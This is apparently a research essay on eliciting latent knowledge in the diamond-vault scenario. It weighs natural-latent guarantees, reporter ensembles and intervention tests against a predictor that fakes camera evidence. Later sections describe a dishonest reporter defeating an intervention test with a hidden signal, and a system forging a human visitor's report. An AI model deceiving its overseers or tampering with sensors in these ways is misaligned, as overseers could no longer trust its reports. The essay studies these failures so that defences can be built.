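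Other observations would favor the human simulator. If X₁ and X₂ are the remarks of two people who watched the video, the remarks share information about what the viewers believe, including their suspicion when they can see the edges of a photograph. This fits Gao's point that a system that predicts people benefits from modeling their mistakes.

The last row of the table gives the owner a useful guarantee. If the predictor makes the same forecasts as she does for the scale and the probe, and its latents explain the connection between the two, then by the translation theorem those latents determine whether the diamond is there, however strange the predictor's other variables are. But there is no reason to expect such latents in a predictor that learned only from video.

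### When fakes are rare

Faking the picture in half of all thefts is a lot, so suppose the thief fakes it in only 0.1 percent of all cases, or one theft in a hundred. The camera then leaves only 0.011 bits of uncertainty about the diamond, and no error in the table is above 0.031 bits. For one camera and the scale, the errors are 0.011 bits for the diamond and 0.008 for the picture. Wentworth and Lorell used an error of 0.058 bits to illustrate an approximate guarantee in their example of Carol's coin, and both candidates would easily pass a test with that limit.

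The owner may not detect the difference. If she estimates these errors from 1,000 cases, there is a 37 percent chance that none of the cases contains a fake. Both candidates would then have an estimated error of zero with every set of instruments, and she would abstain under the fourth step.

The human simulator is right 99.9 percent of the time here, but it is wrong about every faked theft. Searching for good plans can also make rare fakes common among the candidates. Suppose the search covers a million plans, of which 900,000 keep the diamond safe and 1,000 lose it but fake the video. If every fake gives a perfect video but only one safe plan in 10,000 does, the search finds 1,000 fakes and 90 safe plans with perfect videos. About 92 percent of the plans it might choose would lose the diamond.

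Rare fakes also weaken the translation guarantee. An owner who thinks nobody can fake the camera is in the same position as Alice, who knew nothing about brass rings. The owner calculates an error of zero for "the diamond is there" over the camera and the scale. But a predictor that knows about the fakes could use the picture as its latent, and the owner would then get the wrong answer about every faked theft.

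*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* raises the general problem of what happens to the guarantee if two agents' predictions are only approximately the same. In a discussion of their paper, Wentworth and Lorell confirmed that the theorems are not always robust to this kind of approximation, but said that another version of the theory is, and that there are probably other ways around the problem.

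One response is to give the rare cases more weight. According to *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural*, if a latent stays natural when we change the proportions of a mixture of distributions, it is natural over each of them separately. The owner could treat faked and ordinary cases as two distributions and raise the share of fakes from 0.1 percent to 50 percent. Over the scale and the probe, the error of "the camera shows a diamond" would rise from 0.027 bits to 1.43, while the diamond's error would stay at zero. But over two cameras the camera claim's error is zero whatever the proportions, so she still has to choose the right instruments.

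### Guarantees on average and in the worst case

The owner can give fakes more weight only if she finds some, and by assumption nobody can recognize a perfect one. However, she can find cases where two candidates on her list give different answers, even without knowing which is right. She could therefore use naturalness more cautiously, by keeping several of the most natural candidates and rejecting any plan for which at least one of them gives the answer that the diamond is gone.

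Christiano and colleagues recommend something similar for anyone who has to use a powerful AI before the problem is solved. They would train many reporters, using different penalties and data, and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reports tampering. A reporter that is wrong in new situations has probably imitated people, so an alarming answer that people would not have given deserves attention even from a single reporter. This fails if no reporter detects the tampering, or if training rewards reporters for being alarming or merely for being different. False alarms also add up. If 20 reporters each wrongly reject 0.5 percent of plans, together they could wrongly reject up to 10 percent.

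The owner can also add more instruments, as the table suggests, which would make the diamond the natural latent as long as the thief cannot fake most of them. But a sophisticated enough system might defeat them all. Christiano and colleagues point out that even a person who visits the vault is a kind of sensor, and that the system might incapacitate the visitor and write their report itself. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's paper pointed out that people often care about things that typical sensors do not determine even approximately.

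A reporter could work out what a scale or another hundred cameras would show if they were in the vault, and answer based on that rather than on whether the diamond is there. A researcher raised this possibility as an objection to a related proposal. Such a reporter would match people's answers in every case they can check, but would be wrong whenever the imaginary sensors would be fooled too.

Interventions are harder to fake than passive observations. If the owner taps the pedestal, a real diamond shakes and a recorded picture of one does not, although a thief who expected the tap could prepare for it. ARC considered intervening on the predictor itself. The owner would make the smallest change to the predictor's state that switches the reporter's answer from "safe" to "gone", rerun the rest of the computation, and ask people whether the reporter's other answers still made sense. A dishonest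 reporter could defeat this test by using some unimportant part of the state as a signal. While the signal is normal, the reporter imitates people's beliefs about the video. If someone changes the signal, the reporter treats the change as a description of an imaginary situation and answers as a person would about that situation. Changing the signal is then the smallest change that switches the answer, so the test would never reach the part of the state that concerns the diamond.

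Defenders of naturalness can fairly reply that a reporter like this is contrived. The natural abstraction hypothesis is about what learners usually do, and the matches between separately trained models are evidence that there is a limit to how far their concepts diverge. An owner who uses an ordinary predictor and a variety of instruments, and who habitually abstains, might be safe for a long time.

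Christiano and colleagues insist on the worst case because a method that depends on AI being unable to outsmart people might work until AI reaches human ability and then fail quickly, perhaps before anyone has time to develop another. They also found the worst case easier to study, since they could test an idea on a simple imaginary predictor much faster than they could run an experiment. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at about 50 percent.

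The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues does not rule out a tie-breaker, but that does not give the owner a guarantee. If a thief fakes the picture in one case in a million, the camera leaves about 0.00002 bits of uncertainty about the diamond. Any guarantee that allows an average error of that size also allows a reporter that misses all of those thefts, and a search through several million plans would probably find one.
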